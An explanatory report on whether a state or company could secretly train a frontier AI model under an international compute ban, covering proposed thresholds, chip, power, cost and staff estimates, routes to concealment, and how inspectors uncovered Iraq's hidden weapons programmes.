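# How feasible would secret frontier AI development be under a ban?

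## What would a ban on frontier AI training forbid, and what would count as breaking it in secret?

A ban on frontier AI training would be an agreement between governments that nobody may train an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. Its supporters fear that AI systems much more capable than people would escape human control, and they want to stop companies and states from building them until researchers know how to do so safely. No such ban exists, but several groups have drafted one, and they all have to address how a government that signs could know that its rivals are not secretly training a bigger model. The checks that could reassure it are called verification, which the United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. A ban and its checks together make up a prohibition regime.

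### Why the drafts limit computation

Current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training means feeding the network huge amounts of data and adjusting those numbers slightly after each batch. This takes arithmetic, which is counted in FLOP, single operations such as an addition or a multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of the hardware. People in the field use "compute" for both, and also for the machines themselves, as LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out.

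AI models are trained on specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) measures computing hardware in units of one such chip, the Nvidia H100, which performs about 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in AI work. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is any amount of hardware with that speed. Chips rarely reach full speed in practice. At half speed, one H100 performs roughly 4 × 10²¹ FLOP in a hundred days (10²¹ is a one followed by 21 zeros). A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time would therefore need about 230,000 H100s, constantly exchanging results over fast connections. This is why frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models of their day, happen in large data centres.

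The drafters care most about what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they use computation as a proxy. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, say they would limit capabilities directly if they could. A compute threshold is the amount of computation or hardware above which a ban or a duty to accept monitoring applies. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that this approach is practical because AI chips are scarce, expensive and very hard to make, whereas software costs nothing to copy and crosses borders easily. One firm, ASML, builds the machines that etch the chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of them.

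Training compute is an imperfect stand-in for ability because better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a given level of ability requires. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement has historically fallen by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for five years, matching a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴. A fixed threshold therefore allows more capable models each year, and a cheat needs less hardware to reach a given level of ability. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes training more efficient, which is probably the most contentious part of their plan.

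### Four proposals and their limits

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four set numerical limits. The four are the MIRI draft, Aguirre's essay, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), and *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues to prevent superintelligence for twenty years.

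| Proposal | Ban on training above | Oversight of training from | Oversight of hardware from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100e |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100e) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100e) |

Koopmanschap and Barten list the 10²⁵ in the second row as a strict ban. But Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose paper Koopmanschap also worked on, mention the figure only as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny.

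The proposals also mean different things by "oversight". In *A Narrow Path* it means a licence. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from the campaign group ControlAI, uses the same licensing figures. It would also have developers submit plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting a system down, before a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Aguirre asks only for reports at that level.

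The MIRI draft goes much further. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would first have to hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data, and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone could train freely below 10²² FLOP. The draft separately caps further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP, because many of them are freely downloadable and no treaty could recall them.

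How easily a developer could break a ban in secret depends heavily on which limit in the table the ban uses. By the same arithmetic as before, a hundred-day run at MIRI's limit takes about 230 H100s, compared with 230,000 at Aguirre's. Aguirre set his limit above any model that existed when he proposed it, so it would have stopped only the next generation of larger models. Companies have already released models that exceed MIRI's limit. The Chinese firm DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its V3 model, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models over the limit as of mid-2025. People who disagree about how easy a ban would be to cheat may therefore have different bans in mind. A run slightly over a low limit is also much less dangerous than a secret run at the frontier, even though both break the rules.

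Under the MIRI draft, a party could be in breach without training anything. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, any cluster above 16 H100e (which cost around $500,000 in 2025) would have to move into a declared facility, a site that its government reports to the regime and opens to monitoring. Sixteen H100s at full speed need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. The hardware rule is meant to make a forbidden run on unmonitored chips impractically slow. It also lets inspectors look for undeclared clusters, which are easier to find than training runs.

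Some proposed international deals would slow AI development rather than halt it. AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and colleagues, has the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. Companies in several countries then keep building more capable models, slowly and under monitoring, with superintelligence delayed until 2040. All AI research becomes public. Large training runs remain legal, so the offence would be developing AI in secret, and a supplement to the plan examines such covert projects. Cheating might bring less advantage than it would under a halt, because lawful developers would keep advancing, whereas a cheat that got ahead during a halt would stay ahead. But monitors would have to tell permitted large runs from forbidden ones, which is harder than detecting that a large run is happening.

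### Where things stand in December 2026

Talk of slowing AI development has spread from campaign groups to company heads and governments, but none of it amounts to a ban. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China (Axios, "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions"). IFP, an American think tank, wants US officials to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for governments to have the power to block risky training but opposed a general pause.

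The equipment for verifying a ban is also unfinished. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, TIME, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building special-purpose hardware and installing it on site. Any estimate of how well a ban would hold up is therefore about a regime that nobody has built yet.

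### Who might cheat, and by what route

A covert project is AI development that exceeds the threshold and that its sponsor hides from the other parties. If a state instead announces that it is leaving the agreement, or stops hiding its violations, and races to finish before anyone can stop it, arms controllers call that breakout. A covert project only has to stay hidden until the model is ready, so its success depends heavily on the detection lag, the time between the start of a secret programme and its discovery by outsiders.

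The hardest case is a great power inside the agreement. It has chips, engineers, electricity and intelligence services experienced in secrecy. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China would be the initial members of the council that approves challenge inspections (searches of a suspicious site at another party's request), and that council acts by consensus. The two governments best placed to cheat would therefore oversee the inspectors. To address this, Scher and colleagues would have each monitor the other independently, partly through national technical means (a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, which need no consent from the other side). Several Cold War treaties, beginning with the SALT I agreement of 1972, forbade the parties to interfere with such monitoring.

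A state outside the agreement cannot technically break it. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The MIRI draft would deny outsiders AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it allows for sanctions and, ultimately, for disrupting a project by force. Those measures would give an outside state reason to hide its project. Inspectors could not visit, but the state would first have to get the chips.

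A company or private group is in a weaker position than either, because its government has promised to stop such projects and can search its premises and read its accounts. If that government decides to ignore the project, the company is better understood as part of a state programme.

Any of them could try one of three routes. The obvious one is to use a hidden facility, a data centre that its owner should have declared but did not. The second is to misuse a declared facility, where inspectors know about the chips but not what they are running. A forbidden training run might pass for permitted work, such as answering customers' queries with an existing model. The third is to spread chips over many sites, each too small to need declaring.

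Scher and colleagues would prohibit splitting up clusters, or rotating chips among sites, to evade the rules. How much scattering chips threatens a ban depends on how well distant chips can train one model together. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind work in which training needed about a hundredth of the usual connection speed between machines, and they conclude that limits on networking will become much less effective.

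Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem a little differently, into three tasks for the regime: keeping monitored chips from misuse, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding the existing chips that nobody declared. A hidden facility has to get its hardware either from stock that its owner held back at the start or from later production that evaded tracking. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as thresholds come down.

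### What the weapons treaties check

Governments have faced this kind of problem before with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the treaty for each handles it differently. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors more than 700 declared facilities. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Members declare their stocks and factories, inspectors visit them, and any member may request a challenge inspection of a site it suspects, although none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate or routine inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the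 five permanent members hold vetoes. Talks on adding an inspection system collapsed in 2001.

Where inspection does exist, it starts from declarations, a state's own statement of what it has and where. Inspectors then visit to compare the statement with what they find. For nuclear material they also keep books, a practice known as material accountancy. The sum is simple:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

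Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should hold 110 kg. If inspectors measure 108 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. The gap might be due to theft, residue in the pipes or an error in the scales, so an inspectorate that treats every such gap as cheating will raise false alarms. As a rule of thumb, the IAEA assumes that a first bomb takes about 8 kg of plutonium, so the errors in a large plant can add up to an amount that matters.

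Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium, because they can be counted individually and marked with serial numbers, and none get stuck in pipes as plutonium can. The MIRI draft would require each party to file a register of its larger clusters, update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. But accounting can only reveal that material is missing if it was recorded in the first place. Iraq's secret nuclear programme exposed this limitation in 1991, which led the IAEA to change its methods. For AI chips, the initial stock would be hard to establish, because manufacturers had already sold millions of them before any international register existed.

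## How much hardware, power, money and staff does a large training run need?

The number of chips that a cheat would have to keep off such a register follows from a short formula:

chip-time = total FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that training achieves. Chips lose most of the rest waiting for data from memory or other chips. At 40% utilisation, an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest limit in the four proposals, would take about 690,000 chip-hours, or 29 days on a thousand H100s. A run at the highest limit, 10²⁷ FLOP, would take a thousand times as much chip-time, so 100,000 H100s would need about nine and a half months.

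Developers can use fewer chips if they train for longer. A hundred H100s could also finish the smaller run, in nine and a half months. Josh You of Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI computing, estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes at least 200,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take almost five months to finish it.

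Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile for commercial developers, because chips and algorithms improve and budgets grow so fast that a rival who starts later can finish with a better model. A ban would remove much of that pressure. If nobody else is allowed to advance, a covert project can take longer, although each extra month adds to the risk of discovery.

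The 40% is only a reasonable guess. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for pre-training, the main phase, in which a language model learns to predict text. That range is for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. However, training with less precise 8-bit numbers runs the same chip about 1.5 times as fast, according to the figures Denain and Wu use. The chip counts here could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but this matters little because the proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand.

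### Power and cost

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. To estimate a whole site's consumption, Epoch AI multiplies this by 2.03 for other computing equipment, such as network switches, and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion losses. It then takes three quarters of the result, since chips in training usually draw less than their maximum. That gives about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, roughly what an average American household uses, based on the 29 kilowatt-hours a day that Ostrovsky cites in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. A hundred thousand H100s therefore average about 130 megawatts (MW), about as much as 100,000 homes use. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder figure of 10 MW for every 10,000 chips.

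The cost of a run can be estimated from chip rental prices or from the cost of building a site. Most AI companies rent their chips, and Epoch AI takes $2 per H100-hour as the usual rate. A covert project might not be able to rent safely from any cloud company, so the cost of building a site is probably the better guide. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s. That is $50,000 per H100 equivalent, including buildings and power equipment. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a typical 200 MW training campus costs $8.2 billion, about two thirds of it for computing equipment. At that price, a site that could run 100,000 H100s at full power would cost up to $7 billion.

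| Training run | Chip-hours | One way to do it | Average power | Rent at $2 an hour | Cost of building the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 690,000 | 1,000 H100s for 29 days | 1.3 MW | $1.4 million | $50–70 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 million | 10,000 H100s for 29 days | 13 MW | $14 million | $500–700 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 690 million | 100,000 H100s for nine and a half months | 130 MW | $1.4 billion | $5–7 billion |

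Building a site costs much more than renting because the site lasts for years and can do many runs. A project willing to use only 100 chips and wait a long time could cross the lowest limit with perhaps $5 million of equipment.

Electricity for a 10²⁷ run costs only around $75 million, or about 5% of the rent, at the average American industrial price of about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI uses in its model of data-centre costs. A government would worry much more about getting 130 MW to one place unnoticed. It could at least get the power quickly. Ostrovsky mentions that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceXAI), brought a 140 MW data centre into operation in 122 days by installing gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid.

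### What the leading developers use

The largest training run with a published estimate is the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 500 times the lowest proposed limit and half the highest. Epoch AI also estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. These estimates are based on vague public statements by xAI. They imply that the chips ran at about 57% of their top 16-bit speed, which is high. At 40%, the run would have taken about 350 million H100-hours and cost about $700 million.

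OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from early 2025, probably needed a similar effort. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The estimate is based partly on satellite images of the Arizona site where Epoch AI thinks the training took place.

Less public information is available for 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020 and the cost 3.5-fold. If compute had continued to grow at that rate from Grok 4, the largest runs of mid-2026 would have used around 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Ostrovsky, writing in July 2026, still gives 10²⁶ FLOP as the typical size of a recent frontier run. The true figure may lie in between, but the leading developers certainly have enough chips to exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP may therefore already be at or below the size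 of the largest runs.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five American developers at the end of 2025. OpenAI had access to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, drawing 1.9 gigawatts. Its computing power had roughly quadrupled in each of the two previous years. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million H100 equivalents, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's superintelligence lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 600,000. The uncertainty is wide, especially for DeepMind, which could have had from 1 million to 2.5 million. At 40% utilisation, OpenAI's whole fleet could do 10²⁷ FLOP in 17 days.

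No company would use its fleet that way, because it needs the chips to serve customers and run experiments. Tying up half of OpenAI's chips for three months on a single run "would be pretty irresponsible", You told Transformer. A secret government project has no customers, so it could give a much larger share of its hardware to training than a company of the same size.

Single sites have grown as well. The largest AI data centre known to Epoch is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.5 million H100e. By the formula above, it could do a 10²⁷ run in 19 days and a 10²⁴ run in about half an hour. In practice the smaller run would take longer, because developers cannot usefully spread it over so many chips. But it would still use only a tiny fraction of the site's weekly computing capacity, so if the limit were 10²⁴, inspectors would have to account for a declared facility's activity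 very closely.

### The cost beyond the final run

These figures cover only the final training run, which produces the finished model. Developers first run smaller experiments, generate artificial training data, and train whole models that they never release. Denain and Wu compared spending on final runs with total spending on computation for research and development at three companies, using reported 2024 figures for OpenAI and stock-market filings from two Chinese firms, MiniMax and Z.ai.

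| Company | Spending on R&D compute over about a year | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

On these shares, a developer spends four to ten times as much on all its computation as on its final runs. For a 10²⁷ run costing $1.4 billion, the total would be $6 billion to $15 billion.

This range probably overstates what a covert project would need. The companies' totals include work on several products, and a project with one aim could skip most of that work. Denain and Wu also note that they measured spending, and that the gap in FLOP is smaller because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

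A developer that is behind can also copy others by reading what they publish, training on a better model's answers, or saving effort because it knows something is possible. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai's share does not fit, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% if its video models are left out of the final runs. Three companies are too few to settle this. Copying helps only up to the level that others have reached, so a covert project that tried to go past the frontier during a halt would have nobody to learn from and would have to pay for its own failed experiments.

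Reinforcement learning, a later phase of training, adds to the chip-time. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The chips spend much of this phase generating attempts, which uses them less efficiently than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of at most 20%. At 10%, each FLOP takes four times as much chip-time as in the examples above, so a threshold counted in FLOP understates the hardware that this kind of training occupies.

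Running the finished model also takes computation. OpenAI divided its computation in 2025 about equally between research and serving users. A covert project could run the model on its training chips, but a state that wanted to run thousands of copies would have to keep the site operating and hidden long after training ended.

### How many people it takes

Staff numbers are the least reliable of the published figures. SaaStr, a trade publication for software companies, put Anthropic at about 5,000 employees in spring 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the company earned roughly $14 million per employee in May. Combined with the $30 billion annual revenue rate that SaaStr reports for the end of March, that suggests 2,000 to 3,000 employees. The gap is unsurprising because Epoch AI had to extrapolate from older headcounts. OpenAI earned about $6.5 million per employee.

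These totals include people in sales, law and customer support, whom a secret project would not need. But it would need people to build and guard the site, work that companies renting their chips leave to others. A frontier project would plausibly need several hundred to a few thousand people, and much of the work requires rare skills. A run at the lowest limit would need far fewer people.

Salaries also cost less than chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computation for research and $2.7 billion on computation for serving users. That leaves about $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Epoch puts Anthropic's spending on computation at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $6.8 billion in all of 2025.

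### Who could afford it

Almost any government could pay for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, as could many companies, universities and rich individuals. MiniMax, which is small by industry standards, spent enough on R&D compute in a year to rent the chips for about a hundred such runs. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a worldwide count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, so the thousand chips in the example are about one in every 20,000. A regime with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to monitor a very large number of potential violators.

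Few organizations could pay for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The five American developers could afford it, as could the cloud companies whose chips they use. Five of those companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch. MiniMax and Z.ai could not have paid for one such run even with several years of their R&D budgets.

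Many governments could find $5 billion to $7 billion for a site, and some could also fund the rest of the research budget. Getting the chips would be harder. China has enough of them. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of the world total to Chinese owners, and 100,000 would be about 9% of that. A state without a large AI industry would have to buy or steal its chips abroad, despite whatever export controls the regime imposed. Two of the proposals would also cap hardware. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, Aguirre would forbid any system faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the top speed of 100,000 H100s, and *A Narrow Path* would set the limit at a tenth of that.

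The choice of limit also determines which sites matter to inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that even fairly small data centres, such as those with 5,000 chips, may need monitoring because several could train one model together. On its own, a site with 5,000 H100s would draw about 6 MW and could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in six days. It would need 16 years to reach 10²⁷, so under the higher limit it would matter only as part of a much larger network.

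## How did Iraq hide its weapons programmes, and how were they found?

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and passed its regular nuclear inspections until 1991. For the last ten of those years it also ran a secret programme to make material for a bomb. The IAEA's inspectors missed it because they checked only what Iraq had declared.

International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) lists the parts they saw: two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together covered little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq did some of its secret work in the other buildings. The IAEA had the right to request special inspections elsewhere, but it had never used that right to look for a hidden site. Newspapers had speculated for years about secret activities,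 and governments kept what little they knew to themselves.

### What Iraq built outside the declared sites

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor at Tuwaitha that was about to start up. According to Fanack, an online reference site on the Middle East, Saddam Hussein responded by tripling the effort to get a bomb and hiding it from the IAEA.

The new programme aimed to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. One method was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned. Thorne thought that modern equipment had made it workable for a state that didn't care about the cost, though some commentators later called it obsolete. When the search began in 1991, tips from governments pointed to centrifuges, a newer method that Iraq was also working on,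 but the electromagnetic plants were the bigger surprise. Monitors who expect a cheat to use the best current technique can easily overlook an older, clumsier one.

Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq’s Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and that its equipment and staff between 1981 and 1991 may have been worth $5 billion to $10 billion. Ignoring inflation, that sum is similar to the cost of building a site for a 10²⁷ FLOP training run. But the workforce was roughly ten times what a frontier AI project would plausibly need, and the IAEA still had no hard information about the programme before the war.

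Many of the sites were far from Tuwaitha. *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists' collection of extracts from IAEA reports, names seven that Iraq left out of its April 1991 declaration. They included an enrichment plant at Tarmiya, a planned twin at Sharqat, a weapons development centre at Al Atheer and two centrifuge sites.

Western governments did not know how much of Iraq's nuclear programme they had missed. In January 1991, four days into the Gulf War air campaign, the American commander Norman Schwarzkopf said on television that bombing had ended Iraq's ability to build nuclear weapons. Dombey (1991) explains in *Arms and Saddam* that Schwarzkopf was referring to the two small research reactors at Tuwaitha, which the Soviet Union and France had supplied and supervised.

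How close Iraq came to a bomb is less certain. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for one. But the IAEA found no sign that Iraq had ever made more than a few grams of weapons-usable material, and an estimate like theirs assumes that unfinished plants would have worked as planned. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Iraqi scientists and officials for a book comparing the programme with Libya's. *Unclear Physics*, the Wilson Center's summary of that work, concludes that "Iraq almost managed it". According to VCDNP, a Vienna research centre, Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq still failed because the state's capacity was limited and Saddam never made the bomb his top priority. On this account, inspections were not the main thing holding Iraq back.

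### How inspectors uncovered the nuclear programme

Iraq lost the Gulf War in February 1991. In April the UN Security Council ordered it to declare and give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), ran the rest. Inspectors could now visit sites that Iraq had not declared, and sanctions would remain until Iraq complied.

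Iraq's first declaration denied having any material usable in nuclear weapons. A second, nine days later, admitted a little more but left out the seven sites. The first IAEA team, 35 people, arrived in mid-May. Iraqi staff readily helped it find the declared reactor fuel, some of which they had moved during the bombing and buried in farmland. The declared material therefore roughly matched the records, but Iraq also held nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, some of it imported from Brazil, Niger and Portugal.

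The rest of the inspection team searched Tuwaitha for signs of secret work and found empty buildings. The Iraqis had removed the equipment, burned records, damaged some buildings further after the bombing and scattered debris from elsewhere to hide the evidence. Tarmiya was similar, but the inspectors noticed that it had an enormous electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets. Iraq said the plant made transformers, which would have needed far less power.

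The explanation came within weeks. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha right after the team left. Information about an electromagnetic enrichment programme also arrived, according to later accounts from an Iraqi defector. The IAEA then showed its photographs of Tarmiya to veterans of the American wartime programme. According to an inspector's recollections published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, one expert recognised the typical layout of the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The inspectors had seen the building without understanding it, and the photographs alone would not have explained the discs.

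A second team looked for the discs, which were magnets from the enrichment machines. The IAEA reported that year that Iraqi officials refused the team entry at two sites, Abu Ghraib and Falluja, and removed material after the chief inspector had told them to leave everything in place. The team got into Abu Ghraib after three days and found nothing. It arrived at Falluja unannounced. While guards held the team at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others caught up with it by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment, much of it uncovered. Iraq declared its enrichment work on 7 July, as pressure for tighter sanctions grew.

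Inspectors also gathered evidence by taking samples from work surfaces, water, soil deposits and vegetation, since nuclear work leaves traces that cleaning rarely removes completely. Training an AI model leaves no comparable residue to sample.

Iraq still denied working on a weapon. In September, acting on an intelligence tip, a team of inspectors entered two buildings in central Baghdad and found the programme's files. Iraqi officials took most of the files back by force, kept them for about six hours and, as they later admitted, removed the reports of the group that worked on the weapon itself. They then held the inspectors in a car park for four days to make them hand over the rest. But the inspectors had already secured a progress report on the weapon, and the payrolls and organisation charts showed how big the programme was. In October Iraq admitted to weapons research and then to the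 real purpose of Al Atheer.

The investigation succeeded, but few arms control inspectors will ever have such powers. Iraq had just lost a war and needed the sanctions lifted. A great power that joined an AI agreement voluntarily would be unlikely to let foreign teams seize its files. And despite the IAEA's powers, Iraq kept parts of its centrifuge and weapon design work hidden until 1995.

### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

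The biological programme was harder to find because it needed fewer people and no giant industrial plants. Iraq told UNSCOM that it had only done basic military research, with ten staff who wrote ten papers. UNSCOM showed that this was false largely by going through import records.

The records concerned growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts of it to diagnose infections. UNSCOM (1995) found that Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, yet a state purchasing agency had imported nearly 39,000 kg in 1988 alone. Those imports would have lasted the hospitals about 195 years, but the manufacturers guaranteed the medium for only four or five years.

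Iraq said the order was a one-off mistake made on behalf of the Ministry of Health. But the agency had bought only a few types of medium, and not the ones hospitals use most. It had also bought them in drums of 25 to 100 kg, whereas hospitals want packets of a kilogram or less because the medium spoils soon after opening. UNSCOM also had evidence of further purchases in 1989 and 1990, which contradicted the claim that the order was a one-off.

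UNSCOM could find only about 22 of the 39 tonnes of medium. Even if hospitals had drawn all their supplies from this stock for seven years, they would have used at most 1.4 tonnes, leaving more than 15 unexplained. Iraq said it had sent the missing medium to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed it and all the paperwork after the Gulf War. By its account, none had gone to places without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraq produced delivery documents, then admitted it had "recreated" them.

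This was material accountancy, except that the inspectors had no register of Iraq's growth medium to start from. They reconstructed one from foreign sellers' records and compared it with a reasonable estimate of civilian demand. According to the Iraq Inquiry, a British public investigation into the 2003 war, UNSCOM attempted this comparison in autumn 1994 and confronted Iraq with its conclusions in February 1995. Between those dates, UNSCOM asked several governments for sales records. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that Israel supplied papers on ten tons of medium sold by a British company. Chip makers' sales records could support a similar comparison if someone can estimate how many chips a country's lawful users need.

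On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted for the first time that it had made biological agents for use as weapons, but it denied ever loading them into weapons. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* attributes the admission to "irrefutable evidence", but Iraq was probably also bargaining. Its deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had said in May that Iraq would address the biological question if the prospects for lifting sanctions looked good.

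### Hussein Kamel's defection

General Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, had run the weapons programmes for much of their existence. On 7 August 1995 he left Baghdad for Jordan, where he soon received asylum. Within a week, according to UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), Iraq invited the inspectors back and blamed Kamel for hiding information without the leadership's knowledge. On 17 August it withdrew the biological declaration it had made less than two weeks earlier and admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents just before the Gulf War.

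Three days later Rolf Ekéus, the head of UNSCOM, complained publicly that Iraq had not handed over a single document. An Iraqi minister promptly suggested that Ekéus stop at a farm on the way to the airfield. The team found a locked chicken house there with boxes holding more than half a million pages, mostly on the nuclear programme, as well as films, computer disks and prohibited missile parts. Iraq had claimed since 1991 that it had destroyed all such records.

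UNSCOM first heard from Kamel on 22 August, when Ekéus interviewed him. Iraq had already made its biggest admissions by then, presumably because it assumed Kamel would talk. A defection can expose a programme in this way even if the defector knows little or is unreliable, because the government has to guess what the other side has learned. Kamel dismissed as a joke the idea that he had personally hidden the files.

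By its own account, Iraq resumed its biological programme in 1985, after an earlier attempt failed in the 1970s. It did not admit this until 1995, when inspectors had already been in the country looking for the programme for four years. UNSCOM suspected that it existed well before then, but could not work out from its suspicions which sites to monitor.

UNSCOM did much better at sites it knew about. In 1995 its cameras showed Iraq using missile-production machines that UNSCOM had ordered it to stop using, and inspectors noticed that four tagged pieces of chemical equipment had been used in places where they did not belong. Such monitoring took a lot of work. Biological equipment has so many ordinary uses that by that autumn UNSCOM was monitoring 79 biological sites, including thirteen breweries, distilleries and dairies.

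### Why the chemical programme was different

Iraq revealed its chemical weapons by using them in its 1980–1988 war with Iran and against Iraqi Kurds, so nobody needed import records to learn that it had them. *Medical expert reports use of chemical weapons in Iran-Iraq war* describes how Manuel Dominguez, a doctor appointed by the UN Secretary-General, examined Iranian patients in European hospitals and concluded that Iran had been attacked with mustard gas. The equivalent for AI would be a state openly using a banned model, by which time the ban would already have failed.

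Even so, Iraq hid the size of the programme. In March 1995 it told UNSCOM that it had worked on VX, a nerve agent, for less than eighteen months and only in a laboratory. Documents from the farm and later admissions showed that the work had run from 1985 to 1990 and reached industrial scale. The documents also revealed at least $100 million of undeclared purchases for Iraq's main chemical weapons establishment.

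### The false alarm of 2003

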